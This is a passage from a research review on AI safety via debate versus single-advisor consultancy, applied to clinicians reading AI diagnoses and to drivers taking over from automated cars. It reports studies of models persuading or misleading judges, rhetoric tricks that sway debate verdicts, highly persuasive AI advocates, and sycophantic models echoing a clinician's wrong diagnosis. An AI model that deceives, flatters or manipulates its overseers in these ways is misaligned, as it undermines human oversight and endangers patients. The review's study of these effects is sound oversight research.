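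Each judge gave an answer, went through three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, and answered again. The models could cite relevant scientific sources, so the advocates again had evidence that the judges lacked. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
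| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Only 6.9 points of this gap came from improvement during the debate, and most of the rest came from consultancy making these judges less accurate. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, but this difference could be due to chance. Debate therefore seems to have helped both groups about equally, while consultancy misled mainstream judges in particular.

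In the consultancies, about 84% of the judges' final answers were correct when the consultant argued for the correct answer, but only 37% were correct when it argued for the wrong one (the judges' recovery rate). The consultants argued for the correct answer about half the time, so the judges' average accuracy was 60%.

Suppose the consultant argues for the answer it believes and is right in a share *q* of cases. If judges respond as they did in the experiment, their accuracy is 84*q* + 37(1 − *q*) per cent. When *q* is about 0.70, this equals the 70% that debate achieved. When *q* is 0.90, it is 79%. The real figures would differ, since people treat a more reliable adviser differently. But the calculation suggests that judges could be more accurate with an honest and fairly accurate adviser than with a debate between two equal sides.

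*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes the related criticism that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak, and that an "open" consultant, which is free to choose its side, is a cleaner comparison. Michael and colleagues intended their consultancy as a worst case, in which the adviser may be trying to deceive. That is a sensible test for a model that nobody trusts, but it is much less informative about a fracture detector with a good record.

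Real advisers also don't choose sides at random. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people consulted an AI about choices of the kind economists study. The AI gave them 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. The conversations nonetheless moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. But a doctor who asks such a model about a suspected fracture may hear mostly reasons to suspect one, and an opponent required to disagree would correct that.

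One drawback of a balanced debate is that it gives both diagnoses the same number of words, even when the model puts the probability of a broken bone at 95%. The hospital could tell the doctor which side the model favours, but then the doctor may read the debate as a recommendation with objections. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the ideal judge as someone with neutral expectations who does not know which side the untrusted model prefers. Hiding the preference makes sense if the model might be deceiving its users, but if the model is well tested, hiding it deprives the doctor of good advice, just as withholding a recommendation does.

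### When nobody hides a text

The experiment by Carro and colleagues, published in October 2026, more closely resembles the situation of someone who can see the whole case but lacks specialist knowledge. Its 507 participants considered ten technical topics, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and "mirror" molecules. Both advocates were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had no special access to the answers but presumably knew far more about the subjects than the participants did.

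Each person first chose between two general statements about, for example, whether humans had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft, and then between two narrower ones. In one of the narrower pairs, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. The person then read a debate with three turns per side, each at most 100 words long, and chose again. In the consultancies, people could question a single advocate.

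Among the 92 people who read a debate about their question, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. Among the 80 who had a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The comparison is complicated because the debate group started ten points lower. If the debate had only made people guess again, their accuracy would have risen towards 50% even if they had learned nothing.

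The direction of the switches is evidence against that explanation. After the debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong changed to the right answer (35%), while 4 of the 38 who had been right changed to the wrong one (11%). After consultancy, people changed in both directions at nearly the same rate, 41% and 44%. A group that started at 51.3% accuracy and switched at the debate group's rates would have finished at about 63%.

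The final scores were 53 right out of 92 and 39 out of 80, and with samples this small, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Carro and colleagues also asked 89 other people a different question on the same topic after a debate. These people were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing, so it is unclear whether they learned anything they could apply elsewhere.

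People's earlier beliefs still affected their accuracy. Those whose general belief was false improved from 20% to 44%, a large gain that still left them below the 50% expected from guessing. Those whose general belief was true improved from 62% to 70%. A doctor who starts with the wrong diagnosis may have much stronger reasons for it than a layperson has for a view on mirror molecules.

The clearest warning in these results is that people who heard only one advocate became more confident without becoming more accurate. The consultancy group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100 while its accuracy fell slightly. The debate group's confidence rose from 58 to 68, and its accuracy rose too. Rahman and colleagues found something similar when they compared judges' confidence with their results. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy.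 Judges who heard one advocate would have scored better, at 0.25, by answering 50% every time.

### Three judges instead of one

A hospital could ask several doctors to judge the same debate. Carro and colleagues tested a version of this by sorting existing answers into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

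The last figure is the highest for human judges in the study, but it owes a good deal to arithmetic. If each judge is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

In the experiments that supplied the panels, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. At that rate, the formula gives 63% for a majority of three, almost exactly what simple voting achieved. Weighting by confidence added two correct groups out of 72, too few to show that it helps. By the same formula, voting lowers accuracy when judges are wrong more often than right. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

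In another part of the study, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. If the same is true of doctors, a team reviewing a difficult scan should collect everyone's opinion before discussing it. Getting three independent opinions may be practical for a cancer diagnosis, but probably not for every minor complaint, such as a sore wrist.

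### Style and speaking order

In all these experiments the advocates argued fairly plainly, but Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave one side a rhetorical advantage. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had language models accuse two suspects, one guilty and one innocent. The judges had not read the stories. Each side spoke three times, and neither could invent evidence.

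The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques: adding length and an extra supporting reason, adding professional-sounding jargon, adding a logical fallacy such as a false dilemma, or anchoring (returning repeatedly to the facts in the opening speech). They applied each technique to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others. After exclusions, 369 people each judged one debate.

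The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Among judges, 66.9% chose the side that spoke first when it used a technique, and 49.7% chose it when the other side used one. The estimate is half of this 17.2-point gap. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone. The experiment therefore supports the claim that style can move verdicts, but it doesn't show which kind of style does.

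In the untouched debates, 70.8% of judges chose A, slightly more than when A used a technique. Rhetoric therefore seems to have helped the second speaker a great deal but not the first. However, only 72 people judged the untouched debates, so the pattern may be due to chance.

The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and swayed none the other way. Ordinary jargon or padding might therefore have less effect than these debates suggest. But training an advocate on judges' verdicts selects arguments in a similar way, so the screened debates may fairly imitate what a trained advocate would produce.

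Speaking order mattered more than any of the techniques. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Overall, they were right about 52% of the time, little better than chance. The experiment had no group that judged the stories without a debate, so it cannot show whether debate helped or hurt. It does show that a good verdict isn't guaranteed even when both advocates have accurate facts and the judge cares about the answer.

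Of the 297 judges who saw a manipulated debate, 88 correctly named the side with the biased style. These 88 sided with it less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%) but identified the culprit no more often. They named the biased side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Judges who gave the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. In the study by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, the most confident judgements after a debate were right 75% of the time.

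Physical evidence may have helped judges. Those who said they had relied on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Much of the difference came from a story about a missing necklace, in which high-heel marks in a carpet pointed to the thief, while the other side talked about a colonel's large pockets. This is only a correlation, and it varied from story to story.

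### How persuasive an advocate can be

The rhetoric in the detective cases was fairly crude. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive stronger models can be in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their experiments, AI systems and people tried to change strangers' minds in text conversations, mostly about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved opinions 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did.

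None of the 275 people who argued policy in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI average. Coaching did not bring people up to the AI's level, even though 43 of the debaters could study their old conversations and see what the AI would have said at any point. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for a children's charity as professional fundraisers did.

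The AI's advantage came largely from how much it said. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the types of persuader, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how many of the claims were false.

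These persuaders had no opponent, so the results apply most directly to consultancy. They strengthen the argument for having someone point out false claims, since listeners rarely notice them unaided. But an opponent could also fail, because nobody can rebut 37 claims in 100 words. If the opponent answers seven, a judge may take silence on the other 30 as agreement. Strictly limiting the number of claims per side would probably help a doctor more than a warning that the model may be wrong, even though short debates make it harder to present a case built from many small points.

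The effects on political opinions faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This fading makes the effects somewhat less worrying in politics, but it doesn't help in urgent care, where the doctor decides within minutes.

### From lay judges to professionals

The table below shows judges' final accuracy, as percentages, in the main comparisons. Because the questions differed in difficulty, comparisons across a row are more informative than comparisons down a column.

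| Task | Advocates | What only the advocates had | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | People | The story | 84% | 74% |
| Science fiction stories | GPT-4 | The story | 78% | 80% |
| COVID-19 claims | GPT-4o | Scientific sources | 70% | 60% |
| Technical topics | Claude Opus 4.5 | Wider knowledge | 58% | 49% |
| Detective cases, most with manipulation | Language models | The story | 52% | Not tested |

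Debate did best where the advocates could quote a decisive passage and the judge could question them for as long as seemed useful. The text was also hidden from judges in the detective cases, but they could not ask questions, and the evidence allowed more than one reading. The evidence in many medical disputes is similarly ambiguous. Two radiologists, for example, can disagree about whether the same faint line is a break.

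The judges in these studies had little at stake. In the detective study, they earned an extra 50 cents for a correct verdict. No judge had to weigh a missed spinal fracture against an unnecessary scan, and each question had one answer that the researchers counted as correct, whereas the best treatment may depend on the patient. A doctor's expertise could raise or lower accuracy, because it would make false claims easier to spot but also brings firmer opinions. In the detective cases, experience of judging debates did not reliably protect judges from mistakes. Skill may still matter, since the better half of the judges in the science fiction debates were each right at least 90% of the time.

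An experiment that settled the question for medicine would use practising clinicians with access to the full chart. One group would see a model's recommendation and supporting argument. A second would also see an opponent's reply. A third would see the same material as the first, but with as much extra time as the second group spent reading the reply, to rule out the effect of longer thought. The model would argue for the answer it actually favoured, the order of the speakers would vary, and in some cases one side would use the techniques from the detective study.

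Such a trial would need about 900 decisions per group to distinguish 80% accuracy from 85% by the usual statistical standards, and more if each doctor makes many of them. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, only about 45 of those 900 decisions would involve wrong advice, too few for a good comparison of how often doctors recover from it. The researchers could add extra cases in which the model is wrong and give them less weight in the overall score, as long as doctors did not notice the higher error rate.

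Debate would pass the test if doctors who read the opponent's reply recovered from more wrong advice than doctors given only the extra time, without rejecting so much more good advice that patients had worse outcomes overall. If the benefit disappeared once the model could argue for its own answer, most of debate's lead over consultancy would come from consultants having been made to argue for answers other than their own.

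## Whether argued advice helps clinicians catch errors

Doctors judging an argument about a rash have experience with rashes, unlike most of the people who judged debates about short stories and supersonic aircraft, who didn't know the subject. In the studies of clinicians so far, that experience was sometimes enough to catch a model's mistakes, but much less often when the wrong advice seemed well supported by evidence. Most of these studies tested one-sided advice, and only a few gave clinicians opposing explanations to weigh.

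### Advice that cites its sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an adviser called CORA on 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages, checks whether it has found enough, and searches again if it hasn't. A language model then answers the question and lists the passages it used. Each physician took 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

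With CORA's help, the physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

The physicians did much less well when CORA was wrong, which happened in 92 of the 736 decisions, going by the published counts. They were right in 48 of those 92 decisions (52%) before seeing CORA's answer and in only 31 afterwards, a recovery rate of 34%. Copying CORA every time would have given a score of 87.5%, about five points higher than the physicians scored with its help.

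What the physicians did depended heavily on whether they thought the sources supported CORA's answer:

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A passage can cover the right disease and drug without answering the question. Chanda and colleagues warn that such a source may be more dangerous than no source, because it makes a wrong answer look as if it could pass a check. The right-hand column is more encouraging. In 25 cases the physicians looked for support, found none, and nearly always kept their own correct answer, which is how Fok and Weld hoped checkable explanations would work. But checking failed about as often as it succeeded, and the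 physicians couldn't tell which had happened.

These percentages come from only 48 decisions, and nobody assigned the convincing passages at random, so a physician who already half believed CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously. The study also had no group that saw answers without sources and no group that simply reconsidered the question, so some of the overall gain may have come from reconsidering. The researchers used only questions for which CORA rated its evidence sufficient, fewer than half of the original set, so its advice was probably better than a doctor could expect on an arbitrary question.

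### Explanations for the public and for doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared written explanations with predictions alone. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each of 12 photographs, which could show any of 34 conditions. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an early language model that could read images.

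For the public, written explanations raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. Bare predictions raised it by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) took this as a sign that explanations might sometimes do more harm than good. On average they did more good, because the AI was right on 10 of the 12 photographs:

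(10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) = 7.7 points

The same calculation for bare predictions gives 4.7 points. If the gains and losses stayed the same, written explanations would beat bare predictions whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But the average treats all errors alike, even though a missed melanoma is far worse than a needless appointment. Most of the improvement from the AI's help came from people mistaking fewer harmless moles for melanomas.

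The wrong explanations were plausible partly because they described real features. For one irregular but harmless mole, the AI predicted melanoma and cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a warning sign, but a layperson has no way of knowing that it isn't conclusive. This is a problem for clinicians too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* notes that a doctor may have to diagnose the problem and also talk the patient out of an AI's answer.

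The physicians gained 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 points with predictions alone. Zewe reported for MIT News, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians did best without an explanation. On average they did, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = .27).

Xu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions barely affected the physicians, and conclude that medical training protected them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the physicians named the right disease only 11.5% of the time when working alone, so wrong advice could hardly make them worse. Physicians who were already wrong and stayed wrong after bad advice had not caught an error. Together they saw about 380 wrong predictions. If they did as well on those photographs as on the rest, they had at most about 44 right answers to lose, divided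 among four kinds of help.

A comparison with 320 medical students gives the claim some support, because the students did the same task and relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. But Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were never right on a photograph that the AI got wrong. That definition includes people who ignored the AI and made their own mistakes, which partly explains why the "deferential" participants had also done worse without help.

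Written explanations from the AI helped the physicians judge when they were right. Their confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. In a clinic, this could matter as much as a few percentage points of accuracy, because an unsure doctor can ask a colleague.

Specialists may get more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the mean balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists (the average of their accuracy on diseased and on healthy cases) was 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations came with them (p = .013). With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

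### One argument or a list of possibilities

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how a model should set out its case. The study randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan, typing in an answer instead of picking one from a list. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a short answer, as five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood with a reason for each, or as a single diagnosis with a step-by-step argument.

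| GPT-4's advice | Its first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed its first diagnosis when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with reasons | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis argued step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from the step-by-step argument was statistically significant. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the reasoning given with the wrong diagnosis was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists decide when to trust the model. Their result is the best for a one-sided argument in any of the studies of clinicians.

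GPT-4's diagnoses differed between formats, which complicates the comparison. Its step-by-step answers were right in 16 of the 20 cases and its first-ranked diagnoses in only 13, so the radiologists who read arguments also had better advice. The step-by-step group stayed ahead when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but not when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases it scored 94.0%, against 95.8% for the ranked-list group and 77.6% for radiologists working alone. Spitzer and colleagues point out that the format may have mattered least in those cases. The figures for wrong advice have a similar weakness, because they come from four wrong diagnoses in one format and seven in another.

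Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses followed a wrong first choice about twice as often as the other groups, which suggests that offering several options may not keep doctors open-minded. Miller had warned that giving a probability for each option might work like a recommendation, and the ranking seems to have had that effect here. Spitzer and colleagues add that doctors may assume a list of five is complete and stop looking for a sixth. Radiologists in every group did worse than the model alone.

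### Two opposing explanations and no recommendation

A system can argue equally strongly for each option instead of ranking them. Cabitza and colleagues treat this as one form of *frictional AI*, their name for tools designed to make decisions take more thought so that doctors stay alert and keep their skills. A frictional tool might delay its answer, make the doctor commit to a diagnosis first, or show similar past cases instead of an answer.

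In the group's *Judicial protocol*, the doctor first reads the X-ray and records a diagnosis. The software then shows one explanation in favour of a fracture and one against, without recommending either. Finally, the doctor keeps or changes the diagnosis. In *How to Explain in XAI?*, Fregosi (2025) calls the explanations "perorative" because they are meant to persuade and need not be factual. They are debate-style explanations, but neither responds to the other.

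In 2025, Cabitza and colleagues tested the protocol with eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists, using 18 difficult spinal X-rays. The explanations were two heat maps, one for each diagnosis. Experienced readers became more accurate (p = .045), while less experienced readers did not improve significantly. Across all readers, accuracy was no worse than before, and confidence rose on the complex cases.

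A p-value of .045 in part of a group of 16 justifies a larger study but little else. If researchers test four independent subgroups with no real effect in any of them, they have about a 19% chance of finding at least one result below .05. Finding a significant gain among experienced readers but not among the rest also doesn't show that the gain differed between the two groups.

The group's earlier experiment also had 16 orthopaedists assess 18 spinal X-rays, but with similar past X-rays instead of maps. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which is not a significant change. The doctors corrected 11 errors and introduced 5. If each change of mind had been as likely to hurt as to help, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. Cabitza and colleagues estimated that confirming such a small effect would take about 6,000 decisions, and they had 288. Genuine evidence can also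 mislead. For one hidden fracture, the most similar X-rays the software found came from patients without fractures.

The surgeons and radiologists may have done better because maps help more than past cases, because they were different doctors, or by luck. The study's design doesn't separate these explanations or show whether the maps helped at all. For the second diagnosis, the doctors had the maps, but they were also looking at a hard X-ray again, and people sometimes notice a break on a second look. A group that read each X-ray twice without help would have shown how much of the gain came from the second look.

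Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the Judicial protocol may reduce automation bias. Testing this would have required a comparison group that received ordinary recommendations, some of them wrong. Doctors in this experiment could not blindly accept a recommendation because the software made none. The protocol might also replace one kind of error with another. One of its two explanations is always wrong, and a doctor who would have followed a good recommendation may instead choose the wrong explanation because it is more persuasive.

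Fregosi planned to compare recommendations with opposing explanations. At least 50 clinicians and medical students would each judge ten cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Five cases would come with a recommendation, which would be right four times out of five, and the other five with opposing explanations. Half of the participants would see a single system present both explanations, and the other half would see two systems, each defending its own diagnosis. Fregosi expected people to find two systems more credible, as they would two colleagues who disagree, and to suspect that a single system arguing both ways was confused.

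Fregosi also expected doctors to be more accurate with the ordinary recommendation, because it is clear and takes less effort. The opposing explanations were supposed to improve doctors' confidence and their sense that the decision was their own. If these expectations are right, the Judicial protocol would be justified only if its benefits for responsibility and skill outweighed some extra errors. The planned study could provide little evidence about how well doctors recover from wrong recommendations, since each participant would see only one. Participants also choose between two diagnoses, one of which is always correct, whereas in a real clinic both explanations may support a wrong diagnosis.

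### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians' opinions of these tools are easier to collect than their error rates, and several studies collect only the opinions. Relying on opinions is risky. Among the orthopaedists, residents rated the similar X-rays as more useful than specialists did, yet no resident became more accurate.

In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians at two German hospitals read ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible causes were epilepsy, fainting and seizures with a psychological origin. For each case, they saw three short arguments for a diagnosis. One listed two features that supported it, a second covered what would have to be different for each alternative to be likely, and a third gave reasons to rule the alternatives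 out.

The physicians found the plain list of supporting features the clearest and most plausible. Most of them would not have used any of the arguments to explain a case to a colleague. They often ruled out alternatives in the explanations they wrote before seeing the system's, yet they then marked down this form of argument. In interviews they said that nobody had told them how reliable the system was, and they objected to getting the same kinds of argument for easy and hard cases. The study measured only opinions. It could hardly have found a gain in accuracy, because in eight of the ten cases all the physicians had already made the correct diagnosis.

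For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months following the developers of software that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. They also observed three clinicians who tried it on nine infants. The first version showed only a risk score. When it gave 1% for an infant who slightly worried the clinicians, one of them asked to see what the score was based on. The developers then added a graph of the risk in each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the moments that had raised the score.

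For the eighth infant, the software estimated a 76% risk of cerebral palsy, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One asked, "what did I miss?", watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, on which the child did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely. This is roughly what Miller hoped evaluative AI would do, although the software gave a prediction, without reasons for or against it. Nobody measured whether the tool made the clinicians more accurate. The clinicians saw its predictions only after deciding on treatment, and doctors often can't diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence until a child is one or two years old.

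MDTRoom, described in *Within the MDT Room* (Kuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is the closest thing to a full debate in front of clinicians. It uses language models to imitate the meetings in which hospital specialists often discuss hard cases. Each model plays a specialist, such as a cardiologist, and they discuss a patient with a possible rare disease over several rounds. The screen shows which test results each simulated specialist relied on, which ones changed position, and which disagreements remain. The clinician can send a correction to one simulated specialist without restarting the discussion.

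Kuai and colleagues had twelve people with clinical backgrounds, one with only a year of experience, use MDTRoom on one case and a plain transcript of a similar discussion on another. On a seven-point scale, participants rated MDTRoom 6.2 for following how opinions changed, compared with 3.8 for the transcript. They also found MDTRoom less mentally demanding, but did not think they had performed any better with it. The study did not measure whether their diagnoses were right. Both versions contained a debate between simulated specialists, so the ratings reflect differences in layout and can't show whether clinicians are better off with the debate than without it.

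Some of the participants' comments suggest how such a debate might help. Six of the twelve said that the marked disagreements drew their attention to unusual findings. Seven already had a diagnosis in mind when they began the discussion and read selectively, looking for specialists who agreed or disagreed with it. A reader with a wrong diagnosis may catch the error by reading the specialists who disagree, but will become more confident in it after reading only those who agree.

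### When the doctor misleads the model

Several researchers want doctors to form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues found some support for this. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's opinion came first, though the order made no difference to final accuracy. Zewe reports a suggestion that, instead of giving longer explanations, the AI could point out other conditions to consider after the doctor gives a diagnosis.

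A model that reads the doctor's diagnosis may start to agree with it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 difficult published cases to 21 versions of eight language models, some of which were run at several settings. Each version listed possible diagnoses by itself, then did so again after reading a simulated clinician's notes and being told to carry out its own analysis.

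When the notes included the correct diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they repeated the notes. When the notes left it out, the models listed it an average of 5.4 points less often than they did without the notes. This drop ranged from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to zero for one version of Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both, and the more advanced models in the study generally had smaller drops.

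The misleading notes also proposed harmful next steps. On average, the models repeated 32% of the steps that clinicians had judged potentially fatal. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut this to 5%. In the three models tested, telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered accuracy lost to misleading notes.

All of this was simulated, and the misleading cases involved no patients or practising doctors. But a nurse practitioner in urgent care who types "probably a sprain" about the wrist and asks for a second opinion may get the same diagnosis back, with reasons attached. That agreement would be very weak evidence that the diagnosis was right, yet the nurse might count it as independent confirmation. Even the orthopaedists' software favoured the doctor's first diagnosis by design, because most of the past cases it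 showed matched that diagnosis.

A simple remedy is for the doctor and the model to each record a diagnosis before seeing the other's. The model would then lack whatever the doctor learned by touching the wrist, so the hospital would have to give it the doctor's findings ("tender below the thumb") but not the conclusions ("sprain"). Doctors' notes do not always separate the two.

### Who benefits, and at what cost in time

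These studies differ on whether experience changes how clinicians respond to AI advice. Medical students deferred to a skin classifier more than physicians did. The surgeons, radiologists and orthopaedists who gained from contrasting evidence were mostly experienced. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists with fewer than 12 years in the field responded to the formats in broadly the same way as those with more.

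Most of this would make sense if choosing between two persuasive explanations takes more knowledge than rejecting a wrong recommendation. A doctor can reject a recommendation after noticing one thing that doesn't fit, but to choose between explanations without a recommendation, the doctor has to know enough to settle the question, and junior doctors more often don't. Fregosi suggests that interpreting two explanations at once may also overload them. If either account is right, the Judicial protocol suits a spinal surgeon with a puzzling scan much better than the staff who make the first reading in urgent care. Those staff need help more, but a clear answer that is usually right may serve them better.

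Arguments also take time to read. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for its short answers. At 240 words a minute, an explanation of average length takes 47 seconds to read. Reading two opposing arguments of that length for each of 60 patients a day would take a centre's staff about an hour and a half, not including time to think about them. That may be worthwhile for a suspected spinal fracture, but probably isn't for most wrist injuries.

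Participants in experiments have to respond to the advice on their screens, but radiologists at work do not. The radiologists Gurabi and colleagues studied could ignore the fracture detector's output, so they may have missed some fractures for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. If an argument raised doctors' recovery rate by 15 points when they read it, but they read it in only a third of cases, the overall rate would rise by five points. A short warning that appears only when the doctor and the model disagree might achieve more than a better argument that doctors don't open.

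### A trial for urgent care

A convincing trial would start with a reading experiment among the people who make first readings, including resident doctors and nurse practitioners, as well as specialists. Each would diagnose a set of X-rays alone. Chance would then assign each person to one of these conditions for a second reading:

- no help;
- the model's diagnosis;
- the diagnosis and an argument for it;
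- the diagnosis, the argument and an opponent's reply;
- two opposing arguments and no diagnosis.

The model would settle on its diagnosis before writing any argument, so that every group shown a diagnosis saw the same one. It would never see the reader's first answer. Everyone would have the same minimum time for the second reading. The group without help would show how much a second reading helps on its own, and comparing the group given only a diagnosis with those also given arguments would show whether the arguments add anything.

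The number that matters most is the recovery rate. To detect a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), each group needs about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

decisions with wrong advice. For a rise from 35%, about what Chanda and colleagues' physicians managed, to 50%, that is 166. Decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the real requirement is larger. If each person sees eight wrong diagnoses among 40 X-rays, and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 283. That means 36 people per group and 180 in all, or twice as many to get separate answers for junior and senior staff. Xu and colleagues recruited 153 physicians and 320 medical students, so this is within reach. The overall accuracy figure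 would again have to give the extra cases of wrong advice less weight.

The best two or three designs would then go into urgent care centres, where staff would use one chosen at random for each shift. In these centres, unlike most clinics, each X-ray later gets a definitive report. The report provides an independent check on the first decision, as long as its writer doesn't see the model's output. The researchers could count missed fractures, unnecessary casts and patients called back, and record how long each decision took and whether anyone opened the model's argument. They should treat a missed unstable fracture as far more serious than a week in an unnecessary splint.

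The two stages could well give different results. Opposing arguments might raise junior staff's recovery rate in the reading experiment without reducing missed fractures in the centres. The most likely cause would then be the workload, which rewriting the arguments would not fix.

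## Whether a driver or remote operator can decide in time

A doctor who reads two opposing arguments about a wrist spends about a minute and a half on them. A car travelling at 30 metres a second, or 67 miles an hour, covers 2.7 kilometres in that time. Suppose the car's software speaks a short argument: "The truck ahead has stopped and a car is overtaking on the left, so brake and stay in this lane instead of steering around it." At 150 words a minute, this 25-word message takes 10 seconds, during which the car travels 300 metres. The driver hears "brake" only after about 180 metres. If a second model then gave an equally long argument for steering around the truck, the two messages would take 20 seconds, and the car would travel 600 metres.

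A driver in an emergency has no time to follow a debate, but other people who make decisions about automated cars may have more time. A remote operator usually advises a car that has slowed or stopped, and an investigator may spend months on a crash.

### Taking over at speed

In a Level 2 car, the driver can normally override the software by braking or steering. In a Level 3 car, the software drives until it requests a takeover, and the driver then has to act quickly.

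In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on how quickly drivers take over from an automated car. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis they cite, of 520 takeovers, the average was 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In a separate set of 1,143 takeovers, in vehicles from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

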